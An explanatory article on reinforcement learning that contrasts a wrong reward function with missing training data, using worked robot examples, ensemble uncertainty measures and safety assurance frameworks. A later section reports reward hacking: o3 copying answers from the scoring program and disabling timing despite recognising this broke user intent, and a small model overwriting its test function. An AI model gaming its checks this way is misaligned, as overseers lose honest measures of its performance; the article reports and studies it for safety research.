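# Specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning, and how a wrong reward function can look like missing training data

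## Reward functions, training data and the kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software, or agent, takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play video games and steer mobile robots.

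A reinforcement learning agent can behave badly because it has met too few situations, or because its reward does not match what its designers wanted. The two faults can look much the same from outside, but they need different remedies. More experience helps with the first, but it does not correct a wrong reward and may make the agent better at the wrong thing. Researchers describe both faults as kinds of "uncertainty", though they do not all use the word in the same sense.

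### States, actions and returns

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, a starting state and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

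A cleaning robot in an office is a convenient example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot throughout to illustrate how machine learning systems cause accidents. The state records where the robot and the mess are and whether the vase on the floor is intact. The actions are moves in each direction. The transition function covers things like the chance that a wheel slips on a wet floor. Suppose the reward is 10 points for reaching a spill and nothing for anything else.

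A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that reaches the spill on its third step earns a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and one that needs five steps earns $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.6$. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

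A reward function specifies a ranking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this ranking in terms of trajectories, the sequences of states through which the world passes. One trajectory ranks above another if its return is higher, and the expected return ranks gambles between trajectories in the same way. The ranking covers everything that could happen, including things the designers never thought about. For example, if the reward function leaves out the vase, it ranks a broken vase the same as a whole one.

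Suppose the three-step route goes through the vase and the five-step route goes around it. Under the written reward, which the designers use to train the robot, the short route is worth 8.1 and the long route 6.6. The intended reward would rank behaviour the way the designers want. Say it subtracts 20 points for a broken vase, and the vase breaks on the second step. The short route is then worth $8.1 - 0.9 \times 20 = -9.9$, so the long route ranks higher. A written reward is misspecified if it ranks some behaviour differently from the intended reward. If both routes had taken three steps, the written reward would have scored them equally, although the designers care which one the robot takes. A written reward is underspecified in this special case, when it gives the same score to behaviours that the designers value differently.

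Designers who foresee that an agent might break a vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues observe that an office contains many other things an agent could damage, from electrical sockets to walls, and listing them all may be impossible.

The agent uses training data to estimate Q-values. In Q-learning, a common method, it moves its current estimate for an action part of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In modern systems, a neural network represents these estimates. Each item of experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the agent treats the recorded reward as correct. When the robot breaks a vase, the record shows a reward of zero, and breaking more vases only adds more records with the same reward. With more data, the estimates get closer to the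 true return *under the written reward*, but nothing in the process compares that reward with the intended one.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The usual division of uncertainty in machine learning concerns the agent's predictions. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible randomness of the environment and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of the information needed for an accurate prediction. If the robot's wheel slips on one wet crossing in five, its uncertainty about whether the next crossing ends in a slip is aleatoric, because even ten thousand crossings would only teach it the frequency more accurately. A moisture sensor might make some slips predictable, so "irreducible" means irreducible with the same inputs. The robot's ignorance of a basement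 it has never entered is epistemic, and visits to the basement reduce it.

Charpentier and colleagues set out requirements for a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. As an agent trains longer on states from one environment, its epistemic uncertainty about that environment should fall. Its epistemic uncertainty should also be higher in environments very unlike those it trained in (out-of-distribution environments).

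Nobody can read epistemic uncertainty directly off a single ordinary network, which gives one number for each action and no hint of how well founded the number is. A common answer is an ensemble: several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Each of the $K$ members predicts a return $\mu_k$ for an action, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of those predictions around their mean $\mu$:

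$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

When data are plentiful, training pushes every ensemble member towards the same answer, because updates correct the errors that other answers produce. Without data to correct them, the members' predictions depend on their random starting weights and training samples. Five members trained on the corridor might predict returns of 8.0, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1 and 8.2 for the short route, a variance of 0.004. For a turn into the unvisited basement, the same five might predict −4, 2, 6, 9 and 12, a variance of about 31.

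This variance measures value spread, which is disagreement about how much return an action will bring. An observer who sees only the action each member would choose can instead count votes to look for a vote split, which is disagreement about which action to take. The two tend to appear together in unfamiliar places. A vote split can also occur without a value spread, because members that assign exactly the same value to two actions may still choose differently between them.

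Inferring ignorance from disagreement is therefore a rule of thumb, and a weaker one than its popularity suggests. Ignorance tends to produce disagreement, but disagreement may have other causes. The evidence that ignorance produces disagreement also has gaps. In a 2022 review of the methods, Charpentier and colleagues found no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates shrink as data accumulate, although ensembles had helped agents to learn difficult tasks. They also saw no guarantee that the estimates would be meaningful for extreme inputs, where a designer would most want a warning.

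### Specification, technical and assurance uncertainty

Safety engineers classify uncertainty differently because they are responsible for a whole system, not only its predictions. Safety assurance means building a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines why this is so hard when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data. It starts from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards arising without a bug or broken part, because the function as specified or as built is not good enough.

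They write the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

$I$ is the set of inputs the system could receive, $A$ the assumptions about its surroundings, $M$ the trained model and $G$ the guarantees its output must satisfy. The robot's contract is that in every situation on a level office floor, its chosen move must not hit a person. No realistic model satisfies such a contract every time, so in practice engineers require the probability of satisfying it, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, to reach an acceptance threshold.

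The three kinds of uncertainty concern different parts of this formula. Engineers may not know what to put into $I$, $A$ and $G$, whether $M$ will comply once those are settled, or whether good test results justify the claim. Burton and Herd call these specification insufficiencies, performance insufficiencies and assurance uncertainty. Eilers, Burton and colleagues use more uniform names in a workshop paper on reinforcement learning from the same year, *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. They define specification uncertainty as the difficulty of specifying adequately safe behaviour in a complex environment, technical uncertainty as the difficulty of ensuring predictably safe behaviour under all operating conditions, and assurance uncertainty as the difficulty of arguing with sufficient confidence that the system meets its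 safety goals.

In reinforcement learning, uncertainty about the reward is a form of specification uncertainty, because it concerns which formal objective expresses what the designers want. It arises from what Burton and Herd, borrowing a term, call the semantic gap. People's intentions for a system are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than any explicit specification of it. The gap widens as the system and its environment become more complex. It also widens as decisions pass from a person to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context, such as a human cleaner's understanding, without being given a rule, that vases should not be broken.

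Assurance uncertainty is the easiest of the three to overlook, since it can be large even when the robot is unchanged. Suppose testers put the robot through 10,000 situations and it breaks a guarantee in 20 of them, a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. Only 100 of the tests took place in the dark, but they produced ten of the failures. The robot then fails one time in ten in the dark and about one time in a thousand in the light. In an office where a fifth of the cleaning happens in the dark, the true failure rate would be about 2.1 per cent, ten times the measured one. Burton and Herd note more generally that a measured rate which counts every sampled input equally may differ from the rate in operation, and that engineers can rarely know the real distribution of inputs.

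*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) again traces the gaps in safety arguments for autonomous systems to underlying causes of uncertainty. It proposes extensions to conventional assurance that together "may go some way" towards reducing those gaps, which is probably as strong a claim as is warranted.

Burton and Herd treat the training data as an *implicit specification*, because engineers say what the system should be able to handle when they choose what goes into the data set. A gap in the data is therefore partly a specification problem in the sense of the ISO standard. If the robot has never trained in a server room, a planned recording session may have fallen through, or nobody may have listed server rooms among the places it would clean. The same data are missing in both cases, but only the second is a failure to specify,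 and even then the reward may be correct. "Specification insufficiency" in their sense thus covers more than a wrong reward, which matters for telling a wrong reward from missing data.

### Why technical uncertainty is wider than missing data

It would be convenient if technical uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty were the same thing, but they are not. An agent can fail to meet its specification because it lacks data, and also for several reasons that more data will not touch. The randomness of a wet floor is one. Burton and Herd add models that react differently to nearly identical inputs, models so complex that they fit irrelevant noise, and models too simple to capture the relations that matter. (They name too much data, next to excessive complexity, as a cause of fitting noise, which is odd: more data normally helps against that.)

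Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "model inadequacy" for the problem of a too-simple model and list it as a source of error alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They study agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and plan with it. Enough data typically identifies one best setting of the model's parameters, which removes epistemic uncertainty about them. That setting can still be wrong because the model's structure rules out the truth or the network is too small to represent it.

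Their test problem, Go-Right, shows how serious this problem can be. An agent starts at the left end of a hallway, ten steps from a prize at the other end, and loses 1 point for each move right. A status light changes between three intensities in a fixed pattern. If the agent enters the prize location just as the light reaches full intensity, it wins the prize, two indicator lights come on, and moving right earns 3 points instead of losing 1. The environment is deterministic, but the light's next intensity depends on its last two, and the experimenters gave the agent a model whose input includes only the current one. Such a model cannot predict whether the agent is about to win. The prediction that minimizes its squared error is one third for each indicator light, a value that never occurs. The agent's value table treats anything under a half as "off", so the agent never wins the prize in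 planning. An agent that looked five steps ahead with this model never learned to go right, while Q-learning, which uses no model, found a good policy.

Talvitie and colleagues wrote this model by hand to give the exact best fit, so its errors don't come from a shortage of data. An ensemble would not have revealed them either. Talvitie and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Abbas and colleagues that, with sufficient training, the members of an ensemble may all agree on the best available model, which may still be inaccurate.

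The reason for treating an inadequate model as a separate category from epistemic uncertainty is that it needs a different remedy. Data reduce epistemic uncertainty as the field defines it, whereas an inadequate model needs greater expressive power, or a planner that can detect when not to rely on it. An inadequate model is still a lack of knowledge in the everyday sense.

### Perfect learning and infinite data

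A reward fault differs from all of these, as Amodei and colleagues explained in 2016. If the designer has specified the wrong formal objective, maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the objective is correct, an agent with perfect beliefs would behave correctly, so any harm comes from insufficient or badly chosen data or from a model that is not expressive enough. The condition of "perfect learning" is necessary because, with infinite data alone, the Go-Right agent would still stay at its end of the hallway even though its reward is correct.

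We can apply the test to the office example. A robot trained forever with a flawless algorithm on the written reward of 10 points per spill goes through the vase every time and scores −9.9 on the reward the designers intended. A half-trained robot that happens to take the longer route around the vase scores 6.6, so in this example training makes things worse. A robot trained on the intended reward, including the penalty, but only in rooms without vases may well smash the first vase it meets. Experience with vases would fix this.

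The test leaves an awkward case in between, which Amodei and colleagues treat separately. Designers may know the right objective, or at least recognise good behaviour, but find it impractical to judge every action. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set stray phones aside, but it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost. If it throws away a phone because it generalised badly from a few answers, more data about the objective would help, but more hours of driving up and down the corridor would not provide that data.

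The test cannot be fully carried out in practice because nobody has infinite data. An engineer can add data and see whether the problem shrinks. If it does not, the reward may be wrong, the model may be inadequate, or the new data may be irrelevant to the problem.

### Whose uncertainty

If epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, a wrong reward function looks like a clear case of it, because the designer did not know which formula expressed their wishes. But the standard methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty measure the agent's lack of knowledge, not the designer's.

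Marklund and colleagues model uncertainty from the designer's point of view. They use a probability distribution to represent what the designer does not know about the transition function, the state of the world when the agent arrives, and the reward function. The designer may lack facts about the world, which they call empirical uncertainty. But even a designer with all the facts would need time and effort to write them out as a working program, and until then would be effectively uncertain which program is right. They call this specification uncertainty. The designer can have both kinds of uncertainty about the transition function and the state of the world, but only specification uncertainty about the reward function, because they assume that people could in principle write down their own preferences given enough time.

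The account relies heavily on that assumption, which suits a single designer with settled preferences. The assumption fits less well with the cases Burton and Herd have in mind, where a specification is incomplete because stakeholders pursue competing objectives or disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Time for reflection might end such a dispute or sharpen it. The two uses of the term also differ in scope, since Marklund and colleagues extend specification uncertainty to the laws of the environment whenever the designer has not yet written them down. In both accounts, a person or a team holds the uncertainty, not the robot.

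Much earlier work instead treats the distribution as the agent's own initial belief. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the agent a probability distribution over many reward functions, weighted so that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. The agent may then learn to leave vases alone. Such an agent has epistemic uncertainty about its reward, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the designer also chose the distribution, so it needs evaluating too. The designer is still uncertain, now about which distribution to specify. If every reward function in the distribution ignores vases, no amount of experience will lead the agent to one that protects them.

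Most agents lack even that. They train on one written reward, and the members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same one. The spread in their value estimates reflects uncertainty about how much of that reward an action will bring. If five robots agree to the second decimal place on the value of the route through the vase, they have very little epistemic uncertainty left, but their designers may be as uncertain about the reward as they were on the day they wrote it.

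## A worked example of a wrong reward that looks like missing data

An ensemble's votes can split in exactly the same way whether the reward is wrong or data are missing. The small example below shows how, using invented figures.

A robot at a fork in a corridor can go left over a wet floor or right over a dry one. Either way, it reaches the goal on its fourth step and receives a reward of 1. Every other step has a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, both first actions have a Q-value of $0.9^3 \times 1 = 0.729$.

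The designers prefer to keep the robot off wet floors, but they left that out of the reward. Suppose the intended reward subtracts 0.2 for the first step onto the wet floor. Going left is then worth $-0.2 + 0.729 = 0.529$, and the robot should go right.

### Ten agents and a tie

The engineers train ten agents on the written reward, without the penalty. All ten learn from the same large log of recorded drives, in which both routes appear thousands of times, and they differ only in their random seeds. Every agent ends up with estimates very close to 0.729 for both routes and takes the action with the higher estimate. Which one is higher depends on tiny errors that remain from the random starting weights. One agent has 0.7291 for left and 0.7289 for right, so it goes left. Another has the two numbers reversed, so it goes right. In total, five agents go left and five go right.

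The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. According to *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), a large gap is commonly believed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. The paper compares three reward functions for the same task in a simple environment where the agent can only move left or right. The gap is about 0.0024 with a reward for reaching the goal, 0.0485 with a penalty for every step, and 0.0509 with both. An error of 0.01 could therefore reverse the agent's choice under the goal reward but not under the other two. At the fork the gap is zero, so even the smallest error can decide the route.

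More data cannot break the tie. Another million drives might shrink the errors from the fourth decimal place to the sixth, but the remaining errors would still determine each agent's choice. Retraining with new seeds might change how many agents choose the dry floor, but it would not make them favour it. If each agent's choice is in effect a coin toss, ten agents split 5 to 5 about a quarter of the time and all agree about once in 500. An ensemble of three agents would all agree one time in four, which would hide the tie. A program that takes the first action on its list whenever two estimates are exactly equal would also hide it, because it would send all ten agents the same way.

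The tie comes from what the reward leaves out. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference about the rest. This is usually harmless. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a classroom tool that trains agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Because such grids routinely offer several equally good moves, Jueng counts an agent's choice as correct if it matches any of the best actions. On an empty grid, it doesn't matter whether an agent goes down and then across or across and then down. The tie at the fork is a fault only because the designers care about the wet floor and the agents' values don't reflect that.

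### The same vote with a correct reward

Now suppose the designers add the penalty, so that the written reward matches the intended one. Going left is then worth 0.529 and going right 0.729. This time the log is lopsided because the person who drove the robot avoided the wet floor on nearly every run.

All ten agents estimate the value of going right at close to 0.729. They have almost no data on going left, so their estimates of its value vary widely: 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.69, 0.75, 0.81, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97. Five of these estimates are above 0.729, so five agents go left and five go right.

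| | Penalty missing, plenty of data | Penalty included, few drives to the left |
|---|---|---|
| True value of left under the written reward | 0.729 | 0.529 |
| True value of right under the written reward | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Vote | 5 left, 5 right | 5 left, 5 right |
| Range of estimates for left | 0.728 to 0.730 | 0.38 to 0.97 |
| Variance of those estimates | below 0.00001 | about 0.038 |
| Vote after many more drives to the left | still divided | 10 right |

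An observer could not tell the two situations apart by watching where the robots went or by scoring them on the intended reward. In both cases, half of the robots earn 0.729 and half earn 0.529, an average of 0.629. The value spread does differ, and it shows which remedy will work. Where the estimates are scattered, a few hundred drives over the wet floor would move them towards 0.529, and the five mistaken agents would change their vote.

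This reading relies on the rule of thumb that scattered estimates converge as data arrive. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) expects this only if the networks have enough capacity. Agreement can also mislead. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, the ensemble predicts only what the car will observe next, so its members may agree even when a hidden vehicle makes the situation uncertain. Similarly, the agents at the fork predict only the written reward, so they may agree even when that reward is wrong.

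### When the reward keeps the agent away from the data

The ten agents learned from recorded drives. Many reinforcement learning agents instead collect their own data, so the reward influences which data they get.

If we lengthen the dry route to eight steps, going right is worth only $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$. With the intended penalty of 0.2, going left is still worth 0.529, so the robot should now cross the wet floor. But if a designer types 2 instead of 0.2, going left is worth $-2 + 0.729 = -1.271$ under the written reward, and the robot learns to avoid it.

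The visit counts here are invented too. Suppose the robot explores a lot at first and less as training goes on. It enters the wet corridor on 12 of its first 1,000 runs, 4 of the next 9,000 and 1 of the next 90,000. Ten agents trained this way would all go right, but their estimates for going left might range from −2.1 to −0.3. An engineer would correctly conclude from that spread that the agents lack data about the wet corridor. Training for longer would probably add little of that data, because the robot now almost never enters the corridor.

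Suppose the engineers instead force the robot down the wet corridor a thousand times. The spread shrinks, and all ten agents settle on a value near −1.271. They still take the long dry route, which the designers do not want. The extra data have removed the epistemic uncertainty but have not corrected the misplaced decimal point that caused it.

A better exploration method would not necessarily visit the corridor more often. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an agent that uses an ensemble of ten networks to decide what is worth learning. Once this agent is reasonably confident about the best action, it does little to reduce its uncertainty about the others. This is efficient if the reward is right, but if the reward is wrong, the agent explores little in the places where the designers would want it to look.

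*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides experimental evidence of such a gap. In one of its environments, an agent must find an invisible path across a grid by trial and error. A step off the path sends it back, and it earns 1 point for success. The researchers tested six network designs, five of them with some form of memory, and trained each with ten random seeds. The designs with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of attempts. When the researchers subtracted $1/128$ of a point for each step off the path, the success rate fell to 0.00 for all six designs. The penalty does not change the best policy, since an agent that knows the path never steps off it.

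This probably happens because an agent that has not yet found the goal has only penalties to learn from. Each attempt to find the path risks a small penalty, and staying where moves carry no penalty is safe, so the agent stops trying before it ever reaches the goal. Giving the agents a tiny reward for re-entering cells they already knew had nearly the same effect. Success fell to 7 per cent or less, although the best policy was again the same. A reward function can therefore rank the right behaviour highest and still rank the worse behaviours in a way that keeps the agent from finding it.

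Malegaonkar and colleagues could undo the damage by rewarding the agents for unfamiliar observations. With one such bonus and the penalty still in place, the five designs with memory succeeded in 17 to 58 per cent of attempts. The length of training was the same, so the agents had lacked a reason to explore, not time. However, a novelty bonus changes the written reward, and Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither of the two they tested is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a version of the task that already rewarded progress along the path, adding the same bonus lowered success for four of the five designs with memory.

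A similar problem appears in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent learns to adjust a search algorithm's settings while the algorithm runs. Under the original reward function, the agent's policy barely changed early in training, when one would expect the most exploration. Adding random actions helped very little. Rescaling the reward produced the expected exploration and better results, though the agent could still get stuck.

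### Ten agents that agree on the wrong route

Disagreement at least gives engineers a reason to look closer. A wrong reward can also produce complete agreement.

In another version of the fork, the wet route on the left reaches the goal on the third step, the dry route on the right takes four steps, and the written reward has no penalty. Left is now worth 0.81 and right 0.729. Given enough data, all ten agents go left and their estimates agree to several decimal places, so there is no vote split or value spread. But by the intended reward, left is worth $0.81 - 0.2 = 0.61$, so all ten are wrong, and more data would only make them more certain.

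OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent that scored well by doing the wrong thing. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. OpenAI described one agent, not an ensemble, but other agents that discovered the lagoon would presumably have learned to circle too, since circling earned more than racing.

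Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the race as a small grid. An agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by driving laps. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth, although one might expect some agents to drive laps when the two behaviours tie, as in the first version of the fork. Stepping back and forth may be easier to discover than a whole lap. The published curves are also averages over 15 seeds, which could hide a few agents that drove laps.

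Recent language models offer more elaborate examples. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran OpenAI's model o3 on automatically scored programming and research tasks. One task was to write a fast program, which the scoring code would check against a known correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the answer already computed there and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the running time. Exploiting the scoring in this way is called reward hacking. METR found it in only 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but o3 eventually did it in every run of one research task.

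That unanimity differs somewhat from the kind at the fork, because METR ran one trained model, o3, many times rather than running an ensemble, and o3 received no reward for its test scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating presumably was rewarded. *Steering RL Training* provides a more direct test. It rewarded a small language model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems but left a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its solutions. In all observed runs, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps.

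Agents may all choose the same bad action for reasons other than a wrong reward, though. Jueng's grid has a goal worth 10 points, eight steps from the start, and two pits, the nearer one four steps from the start. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10 points. Jueng replaced that penalty with a reward of 5 and trained agents with ten different seeds. All ten learned to go to a pit, and all ten did so again with a reward of 20.

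The agents behaved the same way in both cases, but for different reasons. When the pit is worth 20 points, it is the best choice under the written reward, with a return of 16.86. When it is worth 5 points, it returns only about 4.0, against 6.38 for the goal, but the agents kept falling into the nearby pit, which ended each episode before they could find the goal. Jueng calculates that the pit becomes the better choice only above 7.774 points, and admits first mistaking the 5-point case for reward hacking.

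Jueng classes the 5-point case as a failure of exploration, not reward, which is right as far as the best policy goes. But if the designers regard pits as hazards, a reward of 5 is still misspecified, because it ranks a fall into a pit above an episode of harmless wandering. The wrong ranking made the pit attractive, and the lack of data about the goal made it look like the best available option. On a 25-cell grid, one can separate the reward problem from the data problem by computing the best policy under the written reward, but nobody can do that for most real systems.

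### Why an agent does not correct its reward

Leike and colleagues give each of their environments a written reward and a hidden "performance function", which represents the intended reward. They call a difference between the two a specification problem, and any failure that occurs when the two are identical a robustness problem.

Leike and colleagues argue that robustness problems, unlike specification problems, tend to correct themselves. An agent would probably collect more reward if it became more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome these problems. It has no such incentive to repair a faulty reward function. They conclude that specification problems should probably have a higher priority in safety research.

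The fork shows the argument at work in a single Q-learning update. Take the four-step routes and an agent that has the penalty in its reward but wrongly values left at 0.90. Suppose it already values the next state correctly, at 0.81. When it steps onto the wet floor, the error in its estimate is

$$-0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.90 = -0.371.$$

If the agent corrects half of this error, its estimate drops to about 0.71, just below the 0.729 for right. One trip over the wet floor has changed its vote. For an agent without the penalty, the same step gives

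$$0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0.$$

Nothing about the wet floor contradicts what this agent has learned, so it has nothing to correct, however many times it crosses.

In the argument about robustness, an incentive to improve is useful only if the agent encounters the experience that would improve it. Jueng's agents could have gained 6.38 points by reaching the goal but never learned to go there. At the fork, an agent that overvalues left will go left and discover its mistake, but one that undervalues left will stay away and may never discover it. The incentive also has no effect once learning has stopped. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over lava, then tested them with the bridge moved by one cell. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, because training had given them no reason to prepare for the change.

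The claim about faulty rewards is more defensible, but only for agents that simply maximise the reward they receive. Leike and colleagues also mention agents that treat the written reward as evidence about what people want and ask a person when the evidence is unclear. Such an agent can benefit from being corrected.

Understanding what people want does not seem to be enough to make a model do it. As METR points out, the CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong, but o3 apparently could have. After o3 planned to copy the answer from the scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

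Prompts may still have some influence. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week course project, reports reward hacking in ten out of ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help there either. An instruction with more information about the situation reduced the count to three out of ten. This is weak evidence, because there were so few runs and another language model judged them. Changing the prompt also affects only how the trained model behaves under that prompt, and leaves the reward that trained it unchanged.

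## An ensemble of gridworld agents that disagreed for two reasons

A robot can use an ensemble as an alarm while it works, stopping or handing over to a simpler, safer controller when the members disagree about the next move. But ties would also trigger the alarm. At the fork in the corridor, ten well-trained agents split 5 to 5 only because both routes had the same value, and responding to every such tie would interrupt the robot too often.

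In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022) call this problem "choice overlap" and propose a way to filter it out. In a 2023 paper with Simon Burton, they build a safety argument around the alarm and remark that an inappropriate reward function might look like a lack of knowledge.

### A grid with one unfamiliar obstacle

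The test world is a 10 × 10 grid on which an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal. Each agent trained for a million steps among ten randomly placed obstacles. The 2023 paper does not give the number of agents in the ensemble or the rewards they received.

For the tests, Eilers and colleagues laid a line of familiar obstacles across the middle of the grid, with the goal at its end, then added one obstacle of a kind the agents had never encountered. To see where the ensemble was unsure, they put the agent on each square, recorded each member's move, and coloured the square by how much the members agreed.

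The agents disagreed even before the unfamiliar obstacle appeared. On the diagonals leading to the goal, some went vertically first and others horizontally, because they could not move diagonally and both orders were equally good. At the far end of the line of obstacles, some passed above it and others below. Eilers and colleagues note that the moves on the diagonals are no more or less dangerous than others, although the measure marks them as uncertain.

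Ties also occur off the diagonals. If the reward depends only on how quickly the agent arrives, a square three columns and one row from the goal has two equally good first moves, since both lead to a four-step route. Yet the disagreement that Eilers and colleagues describe lies along the diagonals. One possible reason is that the agents trained among random obstacles, where it helps to keep several routes open. From the square in this example, a horizontal move leaves three shortest routes to the goal and a vertical move leaves only one, whereas on a diagonal the two moves leave equally many. Whatever the reason, the agents' votes seem to split at only some of the ties.

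### From the spread of values to a count of votes

The usual alarm works with Q-values. Each member $k$ of the ensemble estimates the return $Q_k(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$, and the robot acts on the average estimate only while the variance stays below a threshold $\sigma^2$:

$$\pi_\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(s,a)] & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)] < \sigma^2 \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

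The backup policy $\pi_{\text{backup}}$ might simply stop the robot. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) describes the kind of ensemble such an alarm needs. Each member is the sum of two networks, one that learns and one that keeps its random starting weights. The fixed networks make the members' estimates differ until training data brings them into agreement.

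Engineers still have to choose the threshold. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) use the training data to set it at the average uncertainty in familiar situations plus one standard deviation. This rule reliably separated familiar from unfamiliar situations with ensembles of ten network heads that share their lower layers. It failed with uncertainty estimates made by randomly switching off parts of a single network. The threshold is fairly low, since about one familiar situation in six would exceed it if uncertainty followed a bell curve.

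Sometimes the Q-values are not available, for instance because a supplier delivers the agents as sealed units, and an observer can only compare the actions they choose. If the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the observer can compute their variance. But up, down, left and right have no average, so Eilers and colleagues count how many ensemble members choose each action and take the variance of the counts, which they call the action count variance.

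With ten agents and four actions, the average count is always 2.5. If all ten agents choose the same action, the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is

$$\frac{7.5^2 + 3 \times 2.5^2}{4} = 18.75.$$

A split of 5-5-0-0 has a variance of 6.25, and a split of 3-3-2-2 has a variance of 0.25. A high variance here means that the agents agree, whereas a high variance of Q-values means that they disagree. The robot therefore switches to the backup policy when the variance falls below the threshold.

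The 2023 paper does not specify how to normalise this variance. Dividing by three instead of four, as statisticians do for samples, would give 25, 8.33 and 0.33. The order stays the same, but a threshold chosen for one convention is wrong for the other. The right threshold also depends on the size of the ensemble. With division by four, five agents in complete agreement reach only 4.69, so they would always be below a threshold of 6 that suited ten agents.

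The published rule is also odd because, when the vote passes the threshold, the robot takes the action with the highest average Q-value, and an observer without access to the Q-values cannot know which action that is. A majority vote would presumably work instead.

Counting votes also creates much of the problem that Eilers and colleagues set out to solve. The ten agents at the fork differed in their votes but not in their Q-values, so an alarm based on Q-values would not have gone off. Eilers and colleagues criticise earlier work on Q-value variance for ignoring alternative actions, but the 2023 experiment compares two alarms that both count votes. It doesn't show whether either would work better than Q-value variance where Q-values are available.

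### Subtracting the familiar disagreement

Eilers and colleagues' remedy is to compare each situation with its nearest familiar counterpart. They call this "delta to ID", where ID stands for in-distribution, meaning like the training data. In the grid, they replace the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one in the same place, let the ensemble vote again, and calculate

$$\Delta = V_{\text{familiar}} - V_{\text{unfamiliar}},$$

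where $V$ is the action count variance. The subtraction looks reversed because $V$ measures agreement. If $C$ is the highest possible variance, $C - V$ measures disagreement, and the extra disagreement in the unfamiliar situation is $(C - V_{\text{unfamiliar}}) - (C - V_{\text{familiar}})$. The two $C$s cancel. A large delta means that the obstacle's unfamiliarity has made the agents disagree, and a threshold screens out small differences.

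The votes below are invented to show what the subtraction does with ten agents.

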